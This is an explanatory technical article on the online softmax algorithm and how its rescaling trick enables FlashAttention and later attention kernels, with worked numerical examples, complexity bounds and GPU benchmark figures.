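# Online softmax: the single-pass normalizer and its use in FlashAttention

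## How can a softmax normalizer be computed in one pass?

Online softmax computes both the maximum of a list of scores and the sum of exponentials that softmax divides by in one pass over the list. It keeps a running maximum and a running sum. When it finds a larger score, it rescales the sum so that the earlier terms are relative to the new maximum.

Softmax itself is a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights summing to 1. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

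softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / ℓ, where ℓ = exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ)

The total ℓ is the normalizer. Raising a score by 1 multiplies its exponential by e, about 2.72, so the largest scores get most of the weight while every other score gets a little. In *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), both at NVIDIA, presented the one-pass method as a modest reduction in memory traffic on GPUs, the graphics processors that run most neural networks.

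### Where language models use softmax

A language model uses softmax at its output to choose the next word. The model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and softmax turns this long list of scores into probabilities. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and its English-to-German system already had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens.

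Softmax also appears deep inside the network, in attention, the operation through which each token draws on the others. For every token the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how much the second token matters to the first. Softmax turns all of a token's scores into weights, and the token's output is the average of the value vectors under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of N tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

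O = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where softmax acts on each row separately and d is the head dimension, the length of each query, key and value vector (64 in the 2017 model). The product QKᵀ is the score matrix, an N by N table. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into regions where its gradients become too small for training.

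### Why memory sets the speed

A GPU has a large main memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a much smaller and faster on-chip memory beside its arithmetic units. According to *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), NVIDIA's A100 has 40 to 80 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 1.5 to 2.0 terabytes per second, and 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory in each of its 108 multiprocessors, with an estimated bandwidth of 19 terabytes per second. A kernel is a program that the GPU runs as one launched operation. It loads its input from HBM, does its arithmetic and writes the result back.

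A kernel is memory-bound when moving its data takes longer than the arithmetic, so faster arithmetic doesn't speed it up. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* tests for this by comparing the kernel's operations per byte moved with the chip's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed. The kernel is memory-bound if its number is lower. The V100, an older GPU discussed below, can perform 125 trillion operations and move about 900 gigabytes per second, which is 139 operations per byte. A careful softmax in 32-bit numbers performs about seven operations per score, counting an exponential as one, and moves 16 bytes, which is less than half an operation per byte. The V100 reaches 125 trillion only in matrix multiplication, and the units that handle everything else are a good deal slower, but their ratio is still far higher than softmax's. NVIDIA and Dao and colleagues both classify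 softmax as memory-limited.

Memory traffic is a bigger problem in attention, because a standard implementation writes whole N by N matrices to HBM and reads them back. In *An Introduction to FlashAttention*, Lin (2025) calculates the times for 1,024 tokens with d = 64 on an A100. Writing the scores and softmax weights and reading them back takes roughly 4 microseconds, compared with 0.86 microseconds for the arithmetic in the two matrix products.

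### Overflow, and the price of avoiding it

The formula for softmax fails on real hardware if a program follows it literally. Exponentials grow so fast that a modest score exceeds the largest number the format can hold. The computer then records infinity, and infinity divided by infinity has no value. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, list the thresholds: a score above 11.0 overflows in 16-bit half precision, above 88.7 in 32-bit and above 710 in 64-bit arithmetic. (The bfloat16 format, also 16 bits long, trades digits for range and shares the limit of 88.7.)

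The fix works because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting the same number from every score divides the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. If that number is the maximum score, m, no exponent is positive, so every exponential lies between 0 and 1. At least one equals 1, so the denominator cannot be zero. The exponential of a score far below the maximum may still round to zero, but it would have added almost nothing to a sum that is at least 1. Blanchard and colleagues found that the error bounds with the subtraction are broadly similar to those of the plain formula. A variant that avoids the division by subtracting the logarithm of the sum inside the exponential tended to give larger errors.

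From here on, ℓ means the normalizer after this subtraction, the sum of exp(xⱼ − m).

The safe version needs an extra pass. A program reads the list once to find m, a second time to add up ℓ, and a third time to compute the weights and write them out. Each score therefore takes four memory accesses (three loads and one store), compared with three for the naive formula. TensorFlow, PyTorch and the other major frameworks that Milakov and Gimelshein looked at in 2018 all used this three-pass method.

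### The recurrence

Every term exp(xⱼ − m) contains the maximum m of the whole list, which a program cannot know until it has read the last score. *From Online Softmax to FlashAttention* (Ye, 2023), a course note from the University of Washington, explains that the first two passes can still be joined by keeping a sum relative to the maximum so far instead of the final maximum. The two sums can differ partway through the list, but they are equal at the end because the maximum so far is then the maximum of the whole list.

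Start with m = −∞ and ℓ = 0, and for each new score x compute

m_new = max(m, x)

ℓ_new = ℓ · exp(m − m_new) + exp(x − m_new)

The quantity exp(m − m_new) is the rescaling factor. It equals 1 while the maximum stands, and drops below 1 when the maximum rises.

The proof is by induction. After one score, m = x₁ and ℓ = exp(0) = 1, which is correct. If ℓ is the sum of exp(xⱼ − m) over the scores so far, then multiplying it by exp(m − m_new) turns each term into exp(xⱼ − m_new), and the recurrence adds the new score's term, exp(x_new − m_new).

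Take the scores 2, 1, 4 and 3.

| Score read | m | Rescaling factor | Term added | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | none needed | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | exp(−1) = 0.368 | 1.368 |
| 4 | 4 | exp(−2) = 0.135 | 1 | 1.185 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | exp(−1) = 0.368 | 1.553 |

At the third step, ℓ falls even though the list has grown, because the maximum rises from 2 to 4. Rescaling to the new maximum shrinks the first two scores' contribution from 1.368 to 0.185 before the new score adds 1. Computing the sum directly with m = 4 gives the same final result, exp(−2) + exp(−3) + 1 + exp(−1) = 1.553.

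After j scores, ℓ lies between 1 and j, because the largest score contributes exactly 1 and no score contributes more. Milakov and Gimelshein estimate that a 32-bit ℓ can therefore sum about 10³⁷ scores without overflowing. Rounding error becomes a problem much sooner. Blanchard and colleagues derive a worst-case error bound for softmax that grows in proportion to the number of terms, and in half precision the bound is no longer useful beyond about 2,000 terms. They consider it pessimistic and say typical errors should grow more like the square root of that number, but it is still a good reason to store ℓ in 32 bits even when the scores are 16-bit.

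Language models set the scores of later tokens to −∞ so that a token can't attend to them. If the first score in a list is −∞, the recurrence subtracts −∞ from −∞, which is undefined, so a program has to test for this case.

A single pass computes only the maximum m and the normalizer ℓ. The weights need a second pass because each weight depends on every score. In the example, the score 2 would have weight 1 after one step, 0.731 after two and 0.114 after three, and its final weight is 0.087. Online softmax therefore takes two passes instead of the safe version's three, and it reduces memory accesses per element from four to three.

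| Version | Passes | Loads per score | Stores per score | Safe from overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2 | 2 | 1 | no |
| Safe | 3 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Online | 2 | 2 | 1 | yes |

### Merging partial results

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and a rule that takes one score after another would leave nearly all of them idle. Milakov and Gimelshein therefore generalize the recurrence to an operation that merges the results from any two parts of a list:

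(m₁, ℓ₁) ⊕ (m₂, ℓ₂) = (m, ℓ₁ · exp(m₁ − m) + ℓ₂ · exp(m₂ − m)), where m = max(m₁, m₂)

We can split the example into two halves. The scores 2 and 1 give the pair (2, 1.368). The scores 4 and 3 give (4, 1.368), with the same normalizer because they also differ by 1. To merge the pairs, we set m = 4, multiply the first normalizer by exp(−2) and leave the second unchanged, which gives 0.185 + 1.368 = 1.553, as before. The step-by-step recurrence is the special case in which the second part holds a single score x, whose pair is (x, 1).

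The merge is associative and commutative, so apart from rounding, the result does not depend on how the parts are grouped or ordered. The 2018 paper omits the proof, which is short. A pair (m, ℓ) represents the number ℓ · exp(m), which is the sum of exponentials without the maximum subtracted. Merging two pairs adds these numbers and keeps the larger maximum, and both addition and taking a maximum are associative and commutative. Associativity lets a GPU split a list into pieces, give each piece to a different thread and combine the results in a tree. Since the merge is also commutative, the GPU can combine them in whatever order the threads finish.

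### What the 2018 benchmarks found

If softmax is memory-bound, fewer memory accesses should make it faster. To test this, Milakov and Gimelshein timed the naive, safe and online versions on a Tesla V100 in 32-bit arithmetic, over lists of increasing length. They used batches of 4,000 lists, which fill the GPU as training does, and batches of 10, which leave most of it idle, as happens when a service answers a few users at a time.

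The three versions ran at about the same speed on lists of up to about 1,000 scores. With longer lists in the large batches, the data no longer fit in the chip's caches and HBM became the bottleneck. Online softmax was then faster than the safe version, reaching about 1.3 times its speed at 4,000 scores, close to the 4/3 expected from the access counts. In the small batches the speedup was about 1.15. The benchmark gave each list one block of threads, so a batch of ten lists could occupy at most ten of the V100's 80 multiprocessors, and delays unrelated to memory bandwidth took up much of the time.

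Naive softmax ran about as fast as the online version throughout, as expected, since both make the same number of memory accesses. The online version therefore protects against overflow with almost no loss of speed.

The larger speed-up came from fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel so that the data are read from HBM once instead of several times. A search for likely continuations of a text often needs only the few most probable tokens. Because a higher score always means a higher weight, a kernel can collect the five largest scores during the same pass that computes m and ℓ, then compute only their weights at the end. This needs one memory access per score, compared with five for safe softmax followed by a separate selection of the top five. In large batches, the measured speed-up started at a factor of 1.5 and approached 5 at 25,000 scores. In small batches, it ranged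 from 1.5 to 2.5.

Only part of that factor of 5 comes from the online method. Fusing the selection with ordinary safe softmax cuts the accesses from five to two, a factor of 2.5, and the single-pass normalizer accounts for the remaining factor of 2. The gain shrinks quickly as the selection grows, to 3.5 for the top 10, 2 for the top 15 and 1.4 for the top 30, because keeping the shortlist sorted comes to take up most of the running time.

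The inventors made these measurements themselves on a single model of GPU, but they published the code, and the results are close to what the access counts imply. They ran no tests on ordinary processors and guessed that the gains would be similar. Dukhan and Ablavatski (2020) give that guess some support in *The Two-Pass Softmax Algorithm*. On an Intel processor, they found that memory bandwidth limited every pass of a well-optimized safe softmax. Their alternative resembles the online method. It stores each exponential as a moderate number and a power of two, tracks the largest power so far, and scales the running sum down to match. It also needs two passes and three accesses, and on lists too large for the cache it was up to 28 percent faster than the three-pass version.

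### Earlier versions of the idea

Milakov and Gimelshein took their inspiration from Welford (1962), whose *Note on a Method for Calculating Corrected Sums of Squares and Products* showed how to compute a variance in one pass. Variance presents much the same difficulty as the softmax normalizer, because it adds up squared distances from the mean, and the mean is unknown until all the data have been read. Welford's method keeps the mean so far and the sum of squared distances from it, and corrects the sum each time a new value changes the mean.

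The recurrence for exponentials appeared two years before the NVIDIA paper, in the blog post *Streaming Log-sum-exp Computation* (8 May 2016). The post derives it for the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a common quantity in statistics that equals m + log ℓ in the notation used here. A Stack Overflow question, *fastest python log sum exp in a reduceat*, reproduces the function in Python and credits it to Sebastian Nowozin. If the new score is at or below the running maximum, the code adds one exponential to the sum; otherwise, it rescales the sum and adds 1. The post has the same motive as the NVIDIA paper. It notes that memory bandwidth limits the computation on large arrays, so one scan instead of two can halve the time.

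Nowozin wrote that he had "not seen this solution elsewhere", and Milakov and Gimelshein do not cite his post, so it seems most likely that they found the method independently. Their 2018 paper adds the merge operation, the fused selection and the GPU measurements.

The underlying trick is older than either. *dlassq.c* (1999), a routine from the linear algebra library LAPACK, sums squares in one pass, using the largest absolute value so far as a scale. Given the inputs exp(xⱼ/2), it would return exp(m/2) as the scale and ℓ as the scaled sum. Someone may well have written down the exponential version before 2016 too.

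Milakov and Gimelshein's kernels were still limited by memory bandwidth, even with the selection fused in. They suggested also fusing softmax with the layer that produces the scores, so that the scores would not have to be written to HBM and read back, but they warned that this would be harder and left it to others. In attention, that layer is the product QKᵀ, and FlashAttention fused it with softmax four years later.

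## How does the same rescaling let attention run without storing the score matrix?

Attention outputs only the softmax-weighted average of the value vectors, not the weights themselves, so a program can compute it in one pass. The program builds up the average using the same rescaling that online softmax applies to the normalizer. It can discard each score after using it, so it never has to store the full N by N score matrix.

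### The running output

Softmax alone needs a second pass to compute its weights, but Ye points out that attention does not, because it adds the weighted values into a single vector of length d. A new maximum rescales every term of that sum by the same factor, so one multiplication corrects the whole sum, even though the program has not kept the individual terms.

Call this running sum o. It starts at zero, and for each new score x with value vector v the program computes

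o_new = o · exp(m − m_new) + exp(x − m_new) · v

alongside the updates of m and ℓ. By the same induction as for ℓ, o is always the sum of exp(xⱼ − m) · vⱼ over the scores so far. After the last score, the attention output is o/ℓ.

The update also works on a block of scores at a time. For example, the earlier scores 2, 1, 4 and 3 can be paired with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40 (single numbers, for simplicity) and split into two blocks.

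| Block | Scores | Values | m | Rescaling factor | ℓ | o | o/ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 10, 20 | 2 | none needed | 1.368 | 17.36 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 4, 3 | 30, 40 | 4 | 0.135 | 1.553 | 47.06 | 30.3 |

The first block gives o = 10 + 0.368 · 20 = 17.36. In the second block the maximum rises to 4, which shrinks the old sum to 2.35, and the new terms add 30 + 0.368 · 40 = 44.72. The output is 47.06/1.553 = 30.3. Calculating the softmax directly gives weights of 0.087, 0.032, 0.644 and 0.237, and the average of the four values under these weights is also 30.3. The normalized output after the first block, 12.7, is the correct attention output for a token that attends only to the first two tokens.

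### Saving memory: Rabe and Staats

Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, used this method to save memory. They moved the division by the normalizer to the end, so a program can sum exp(xⱼ) · vⱼ and exp(xⱼ) separately and divide once. This version can overflow, so they added a running maximum and rescaled both sums whenever it rose. For one query, the program stores only the two sums, o and ℓ, and the maximum, m, however long the text is.

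A strictly sequential program would run slowly on parallel hardware, so the code in "Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory" works in blocks, by default 1,024 queries by 4,096 keys. It computes a separate m, ℓ and o for each block of keys and merges them at the end. With about √N keys per block, there are about √N partial results to keep, so memory grows in proportion to √N.

Rabe and Staats tested their code with one attention head on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. At 16,384 tokens, standard attention needed 1 GB of memory beyond its inputs and outputs, which is the size of the score matrix in 32-bit numbers. Their version needed 17 MB, which they report as a 59-fold reduction, and ran 13 percent slower. Nearly all of that 17 MB was one default block of scores, which takes up 16 MB. When they also computed gradients, as training requires, their version cut the extra memory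 from 2 GB to 64 MB, a 32-fold reduction, and ran 35 percent slower. Most of that slowdown comes from discarding intermediate results and computing them again. Standard attention ran out of memory at 65,536 tokens, while their version still worked at about a million.

A program can also save memory by splitting only the queries into blocks, which needs no rescaling because each block contains complete rows of scores. But the rows get longer with the text, so under a fixed memory limit each block must hold fewer queries. Rabe and Staats found that this approach slowed down significantly once blocks shrank to 64 queries or fewer. Splitting the keys as well avoids this problem but requires rescaling.

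Jang and colleagues had already published the delayed division in 2019 as "lazy softmax", which Rabe and Staats learned only after releasing their first draft. Jang and colleagues wanted to save memory bandwidth when several chips share the keys and values, and they did not deal with overflow or gradients. Rabe and Staats do not cite Milakov and Gimelshein in their 2021 paper, so they appear to have reached the rescaling independently. Dao and colleagues cite Milakov and Gimelshein's 2018 paper for the technique and Rabe and Staats, among others, for using it in attention. Dao (2023) divides the credit the same way in *FlashAttention-2*.

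### FlashAttention's forward pass

FlashAttention applies the rescaling to blocks small enough to fit in on-chip memory, a technique known as tiling. If on-chip memory holds M numbers, Dao and colleagues put M/(4d) keys and their values in one block and at most d queries in another. The forward pass, which computes the attention output, works as follows.

1. Load a block of keys and values from HBM.
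2. Load a block of queries, together with the output, m and ℓ that these queries have so far.
3. Compute the scores for this pair of blocks. Find the largest score in each row, subtract it, exponentiate and add up.
4. Merge each row's results with its earlier m and ℓ, rescale its earlier output and add the new weighted values.
5. Write the updated output, m and ℓ back to HBM, and return to step 2 for the next block of queries.

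After the last block of queries, the kernel returns to step 1 for the next block of keys. One kernel does all of this, so the scores never leave the chip. The 2022 algorithm stores o/ℓ instead of o, so it multiplies by the old ℓ and divides by the new one at every update. In the example above, HBM would hold 12.7 after the first block and 30.3 after the second. FlashAttention-2 postpones the division to the end.

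Suppose there are 1,024 tokens, d is 64 and the chip has room for 65,536 numbers, which is 128 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Each key block then has 256 keys and each query block has 64 queries, so the kernel works through 4 blocks of keys and 16 blocks of queries. It holds 16,384 scores at a time, while the full matrix has 1,048,576.

### The backward pass

Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how the model's error would change with each query, key and value. Standard implementations store the N by N matrix of softmax weights, P, for this purpose. FlashAttention stores only the output and each row's final m and ℓ. It loads the queries and keys again, recomputes a block of scores S and obtains the weights directly:

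Pᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ − mᵢ) / ℓᵢ

The kernel already has the final maximum and normalizer, so this pass involves no rescaling.

Write dO for the gradient of the error with respect to the output O, and similarly for the other matrices. Leaving out the constant 1/√d, the gradients are

dV = PᵀdO

dP = dO Vᵀ

dSᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ (dPᵢⱼ − Dᵢ), where Dᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ dPᵢⱼ

dQ = dS K and dK = dSᵀQ

The term Dᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ dPᵢⱼ sums over a whole row of N entries, which may not fit on the chip. But dPᵢⱼ is the dot product of dOᵢ with the value vector vⱼ, so the sum equals the dot product of dOᵢ with Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ, which is the output Oᵢ. The kernel can therefore compute Dᵢ from two vectors of length d and process each block without loading the rest of the row.

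Recomputing the scores adds one matrix product to the four in a standard backward pass. By Dao's count, the backward pass then has five and the forward pass has two, so the total rises from six to seven, or about 17 percent. In return, the extra memory grows in proportion to N instead of N².

### How much memory traffic does this save?

Standard attention makes on the order of Nd + N² transfers to and from HBM. The Nd term comes from reading the inputs and writing the output, and the N² term comes from writing and reading the scores and weights.

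FlashAttention loads each key and value once. For every block of keys, though, it goes through all the queries and partial outputs, which takes about Nd transfers. Since a block of keys has to fit on the chip, it can contain on the order of M/d keys, so there are about N/(M/d) = Nd/M blocks. Multiplying the two gives

Nd · Nd/M = N²d²/M

This formula holds for M between d and Nd. FlashAttention reduces traffic when M is larger than d², by a factor of order M/d². In the example with 1,024 tokens, M/d² is 16, but constant factors reduce the actual saving to a factor of about 5. The forward pass makes roughly 0.9 million transfers with FlashAttention and 4.5 million with the standard method.

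The formula predicts smaller gains with larger heads or less on-chip memory, and Dao and colleagues observed both. The speed-up over standard attention was lower with d = 128 than with d = 64, and lower on NVIDIA's T4, which has less on-chip memory than the A100. It was slightly higher on the RTX 3090, whose main memory has lower bandwidth.

### Could another algorithm do better?

Dao and colleagues prove that no exact algorithm can improve on the order of N²d²/M transfers for all M between d and Nd at once. They consider only the case where M is about Nd and nearly everything fits on the chip. There, N²d²/M equals Nd, and any algorithm needs that many transfers just to read the inputs and write the output. The proof does not rule out an algorithm that does better at all the smaller sizes, which are the ones that matter for long texts. They left bounds for particular values of M to future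 work.

Saha and Ye (2024), in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?*, closed this gap by proving that N²d²/M is optimal, up to a constant factor, whenever M is at least d². The idea is that a chip with room for M numbers can hold at most about M/d queries and M/d keys, which give M²/d² scores. The chip therefore has to refill its memory about N²d²/M² times to cover all N² scores, and each refill takes M transfers. Saha and Ye also extend the bound to faster methods of matrix multiplication, in a model where the entries come from a large finite field. For M below d², they give an algorithm that writes the score matrix to memory and needs fewer transfers than FlashAttention, on the order of N²d/√M. *On Fine-Grained I/O Complexity of Attention Backward Passes* (2024) finds that FlashAttention's backward pass is also optimal when on-chip memory is large.

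These results concern the order of growth, so a kernel could still be several times better than the 2022 one. They also assume that the algorithm computes the scores. *FlashBoB* (2026) states the bound only for methods that recompute scores through the standard matrix product, not for arbitrary algorithms. Approximate attention can avoid computing the scores. Papp, Sobczyk and Zouzias (2026), in *Approaching I/O-optimality for Approximate Attention*, analyze a method that replaces the exponential with a polynomial, which lets a program combine the keys with the values before using the queries. The method's traffic grows almost linearly with N, but the theory requires small entries in Q, K and V and a head dimension that grows no faster than log N.

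### Less traffic or less arithmetic?

FlashAttention does more arithmetic than standard attention but moves less data, so timing the two shows which matters more. Dao and colleagues ran the forward and backward passes of both on an A100 with the dimensions of the language model GPT-2 medium, using 1,024 tokens, 16 heads with d = 64, and 64 texts at a time.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
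|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GFLOPs, billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| HBM traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (ms) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention does 13 percent more arithmetic than standard attention but runs 5.7 times as fast. The operation counts look about 12 times too low for 64 texts, so only their ratio is reliable. At the A100's bandwidth of 1.5 to 2.0 terabytes per second, moving standard attention's 40.3 GB takes at least 20 milliseconds, about half its running time. Moving FlashAttention's 4.4 GB takes 2 to 3 milliseconds, well under half its running time, so most of that time must have other causes.

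A second test changed only the block size. Larger blocks mean fewer passes over the queries, and the forward pass got faster as the blocks grew to about 256 keys. Beyond that size, the paper reports, other factors such as arithmetic limited the speed.

This distinction between traffic and arithmetic also helps explain why Rabe and Staats saved memory but not time. Dao and colleagues note in an appendix that the earlier work reduced peak memory use, while theirs reduced the number of reads and writes. A program can save memory by writing each block of scores to HBM, reading it back and reusing the space, but it still moves all N² scores. Rabe and Staats's default block of 16 MB is far larger than the 192 KB of on-chip memory in each A100 multiprocessor. Their code also keeps a temporary output for every block of keys until the final merge, whereas FlashAttention updates a single output. In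 the backward pass, their code recomputes the temporary outputs, while FlashAttention uses the formula for Dᵢ.

Rabe and Staats give another reason in a later revision of their paper. They say standard attention already balances arithmetic and memory bandwidth well on TPUs, so there was less time to save. Both explanations may be right, since the first concerns the program rather than the chip.

### What online softmax contributes

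Online softmax is one of several techniques behind FlashAttention's speed-up, and it saves memory traffic in attention only if the scores stay on the chip, which fusion makes possible. Dao and colleagues started from the code of Apex FMHA, NVIDIA's fused attention kernel for texts of up to 512 tokens. With the forward and backward passes combined, FlashAttention was 4 percent slower than this kernel at 128 tokens, 8 percent faster at 256 and 5 percent faster at 512. So for short texts, fusion alone gives nearly all the speed.

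Tiling lets a fused kernel handle long texts, and Dao and colleagues ran theirs on up to 65,536 tokens. Recomputing the attention weights in the backward pass removes the need to store their matrix. The older kernel writes that matrix to HBM, and at 512 tokens its forward pass took 1.14 milliseconds, compared with 0.81 for FlashAttention. Its backward pass was faster, at 1.81 milliseconds compared with 2.00, because it had no scores to recompute.

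Online softmax lets a kernel process the keys tile by tile in a single pass. Without it, a kernel could still avoid storing the score matrix by recomputing the scores in each of safe softmax's three passes, as Ye's note implies, but the forward pass would need four matrix products. The one-pass normalizer of 2018 would reduce this to three, and the running output reduces it to two. By this count, the rescaling halves the matrix arithmetic of a tiled forward pass. It also avoids reloading the keys.

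### Splitting the keys among processors

Because partial results can be merged in any order, different processors can handle different keys. *Flash-Decoding for long-context inference* (Dao, Haziza and colleagues, 2023) uses this to speed up text generation, where the model processes one new query at a time. FlashAttention divides its work by text, head and query, so with a single text it used less than 1 percent of the GPU. Flash-Decoding also splits the keys and values into chunks and processes them in parallel. For each chunk and query it saves one extra number, m + log ℓ, which a second kernel uses to weight the partial outputs. Generation with the 34-billion-parameter model CodeLlama became up to 8 times faster on very long texts. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel, 2023) extends the idea to many chips. Each chip keeps one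 block of queries and passes blocks of keys and values to its neighbor in a ring, rescaling its running results as each block arrives. If the arithmetic on a block takes longer than the transfer, the communication adds no time. That requires blocks of about 1,000 tokens on A100s connected by NVIDIA's NVLink, but about 24,500 over the slower InfiniBand network. On 32 A100s, Ring Attention increased the maximum text length for training a 7-billion-parameter model from about 128,000 tokens to about 4 million, in proportion to the number of chips.

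## Do the newest kernels still need the rescaling, and is the result exact?

The newest kernels seldom rescale, and one has dropped the running maximum for some kinds of attention. Most can still rescale when needed, because real models sometimes produce scores that would overflow without it. The result is exact in exact arithmetic, but every kernel rounds, and several kernels from 2026 also approximate the exponential with an error larger than the rounding error.

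### FlashAttention-2 divides once

FlashAttention removed most of the HBM traffic, so arithmetic became the next limit. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit matrix products, but only 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second outside them. Dao therefore counts each operation outside the matrix products as taking 16 times as long. These slower operations include exponentials, rescaling and division.

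FlashAttention-2 (2023) cuts some of the rescaling by dividing by ℓ only once, after the last block. For the backward pass, it stores one number per query, m + log ℓ, instead of two.

Dao also swapped the inner and outer loops. FlashAttention-2 holds a block of queries on the chip and goes through the keys, so m, ℓ and o stay there until they are final instead of returning to HBM after every block. Blocks of queries can then be processed independently, so the GPU can run each on a different multiprocessor. This helps most with long texts, when a batch holds too few texts to occupy the whole chip. Dao credits the swap to Phil Tillet, who had already used it in a kernel written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. On an A100, FlashAttention-2 ran about twice as fast as the original and reached 50 to 73 percent of the chip's peak rate, compared with 25 to 40 percent for the original.

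The published algorithm has a misprint that would make a program copied from it give wrong outputs. It multiplies the old output by the inverse of exp(m_old − m_new) instead of by exp(m_old − m_new) itself, which the paper correctly uses for ℓ. In the earlier example, with scores 2, 1, 4 and 3 and values 10, 20, 30 and 40, the misprint would multiply the first block's sum by 7.39 instead of 0.135. The output would be 111, although a weighted average of these values cannot exceed 40.

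### Exponentials now take as long as matrix products

NVIDIA has since sped up matrix multiplication much more than anything else on the chip. According to *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), each multiprocessor of the B200 performs 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle, twice as many as on the older H100, but still only 16 exponentials. For a block of 128 queries and 128 keys with d = 128, the two matrix products take

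4 · 128³ / 8,192 = 1,024 cycles

and the exponentials take

128² / 16 = 1,024 cycles.

On the H100, the same matrix products take 2,048 cycles, and the exponentials take half as long. Separate units do the two jobs, so a kernel can run them at the same time. FlashAttention-4 alternates between two blocks of queries, multiplying matrices for one while it computes the softmax of the other. But on the B200 this overlap leaves no spare time, and the kernel also has to find maxima, rescale and convert the weights to 16 bits.

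HBM is now a minor concern by comparison. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) profiled a backward kernel on 8,192 tokens and found HBM active 3 percent of the time and the matrix units 75 percent. The backward pass is limited mainly by data movement within the chip. Zadouri and colleagues estimate 3,328 cycles per block for reading and writing shared on-chip memory, compared with 2,560 for the five matrix products and 1,024 for the exponentials.

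AMD's chips have a similar imbalance. Wu, Korhonen and Carabano Bravo (2026) calculate in *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* that AMD's MI355X performs 128 matrix operations per exponential in bfloat16 and 512 with 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. NVIDIA doubled the exponential rate on the newer GB300, but that chip still performs about 1,400 matrix operations per exponential with 4-bit numbers.

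FlashAttention-4 relieves the exponential unit by computing 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic units. It splits each power of two into 2ⁿ · 2ᶠ, where n is a whole number and f lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 2ⁿ only changes the exponent bits of a floating-point number. For the other factor, a companion blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, gives the polynomial

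2ᶠ ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

Computing every exponential this way would use too many registers, the small stores in which each thread keeps its working numbers.

### Rescaling only after a large rise

FlashAttention-4 also skips most of the rescaling. The subtracted reference cancels, so it can be somewhat below the maximum as long as nothing overflows. FlashAttention-4 therefore keeps its old reference until a new score exceeds it by more than a threshold. That threshold is typically about 5.5 in the units used here, which corresponds to a factor of 256 in the exponential.

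In the example, the maximum rises from 2 to 4, which is a factor of only 7.39. The kernel would leave the reference at 2 and compute

ℓ = 1 + 0.368 + 7.389 + 2.718 = 11.475

o = 10 · 1 + 20 · 0.368 + 30 · 7.389 + 40 · 2.718 = 347.76

Both sums are 7.39 times as large as they were with the reference at 4. The factor cancels when you divide them, so the output is still 347.76/11.475 = 30.3.

The scaling factor cancels only if ℓ and o share the same reference. A kernel that updated ℓ for the new maximum but left o alone would return 347.76/1.553 = 224. Zadouri and colleagues are a little unclear about this, because they write out the condition only for o and then describe the last step as normalizing by the true maximum. With a shared reference, the kernel divides o by ℓ and never needs the true maximum.

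The kernel compares each new maximum with the reference, not with the previous maximum, so small rises can't add up to push weights above 256. Weights as large as 256 are harmless in BF16, which has the same relative precision there as at 1, and 32-bit sums can easily hold the larger totals. A group of 32 threads, each handling one query, rescales if any of its queries needs it. FlashAttention-4 also assigns the rescaling to different threads from those that compute exponentials.

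FlashAttention-4 reached 71 percent of the B200's peak rate, and its forward pass ran 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library. NVIDIA has since built many of the same techniques into cuDNN, and according to the blog post, the latest version performs about as well as FlashAttention-4.

### Fixing the shift in advance

In a September 2026 draft, Stashuk and colleagues at Meta and Colfax Research remove rescaling entirely for dense attention with d = 128. In dense attention, every token attends to every other, as in many image and video models. Their kernel subtracts a constant chosen before the program runs, so it doesn't need to track a maximum. With a constant of 0, the example gives ℓ = 84.79 and o = 2,569.6, and the output is again 30.3. They credit the idea to *FlashDecoding++*, a 2023 system for text generation, and extend it to training.

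This is essentially naive softmax with an offset, so the kernel loses the overflow protection that the maximum provided. If a score exceeds the constant by more than about 88, its exponential overflows the number format. If all of a query's scores are far below the constant, every weight can round to zero, and the normalization then divides by zero. The instructions that compute the exponentials can also return NaN ("not a number") near the bottom of their range. Stashuk and colleagues say that users must either guarantee that scores stay in range or switch to the online method.

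That guarantee may be hard to give. Stashuk and colleagues tested random Gaussian inputs, one set for each text length, and real models can behave very differently. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, Hu (2026) found scores above 500, and sometimes above 1,000, in a few late layers of the video model Wan2.1.

Stashuk and colleagues are more cautious with causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Their kernel takes each query's shift from the largest score in its first block of keys and keeps it. It checks the sums for numerical failure, and a second launch recomputes any failed tile of 256 queries with the online method. No tile failed in the tests with d = 128. With d = 64, the checks flagged 1 of 24,576 groups of queries at 16,384 tokens and 5 of 49,152 at 32,768 tokens. For the shortest causal texts, of 1,024 tokens, they still use the online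 method throughout.

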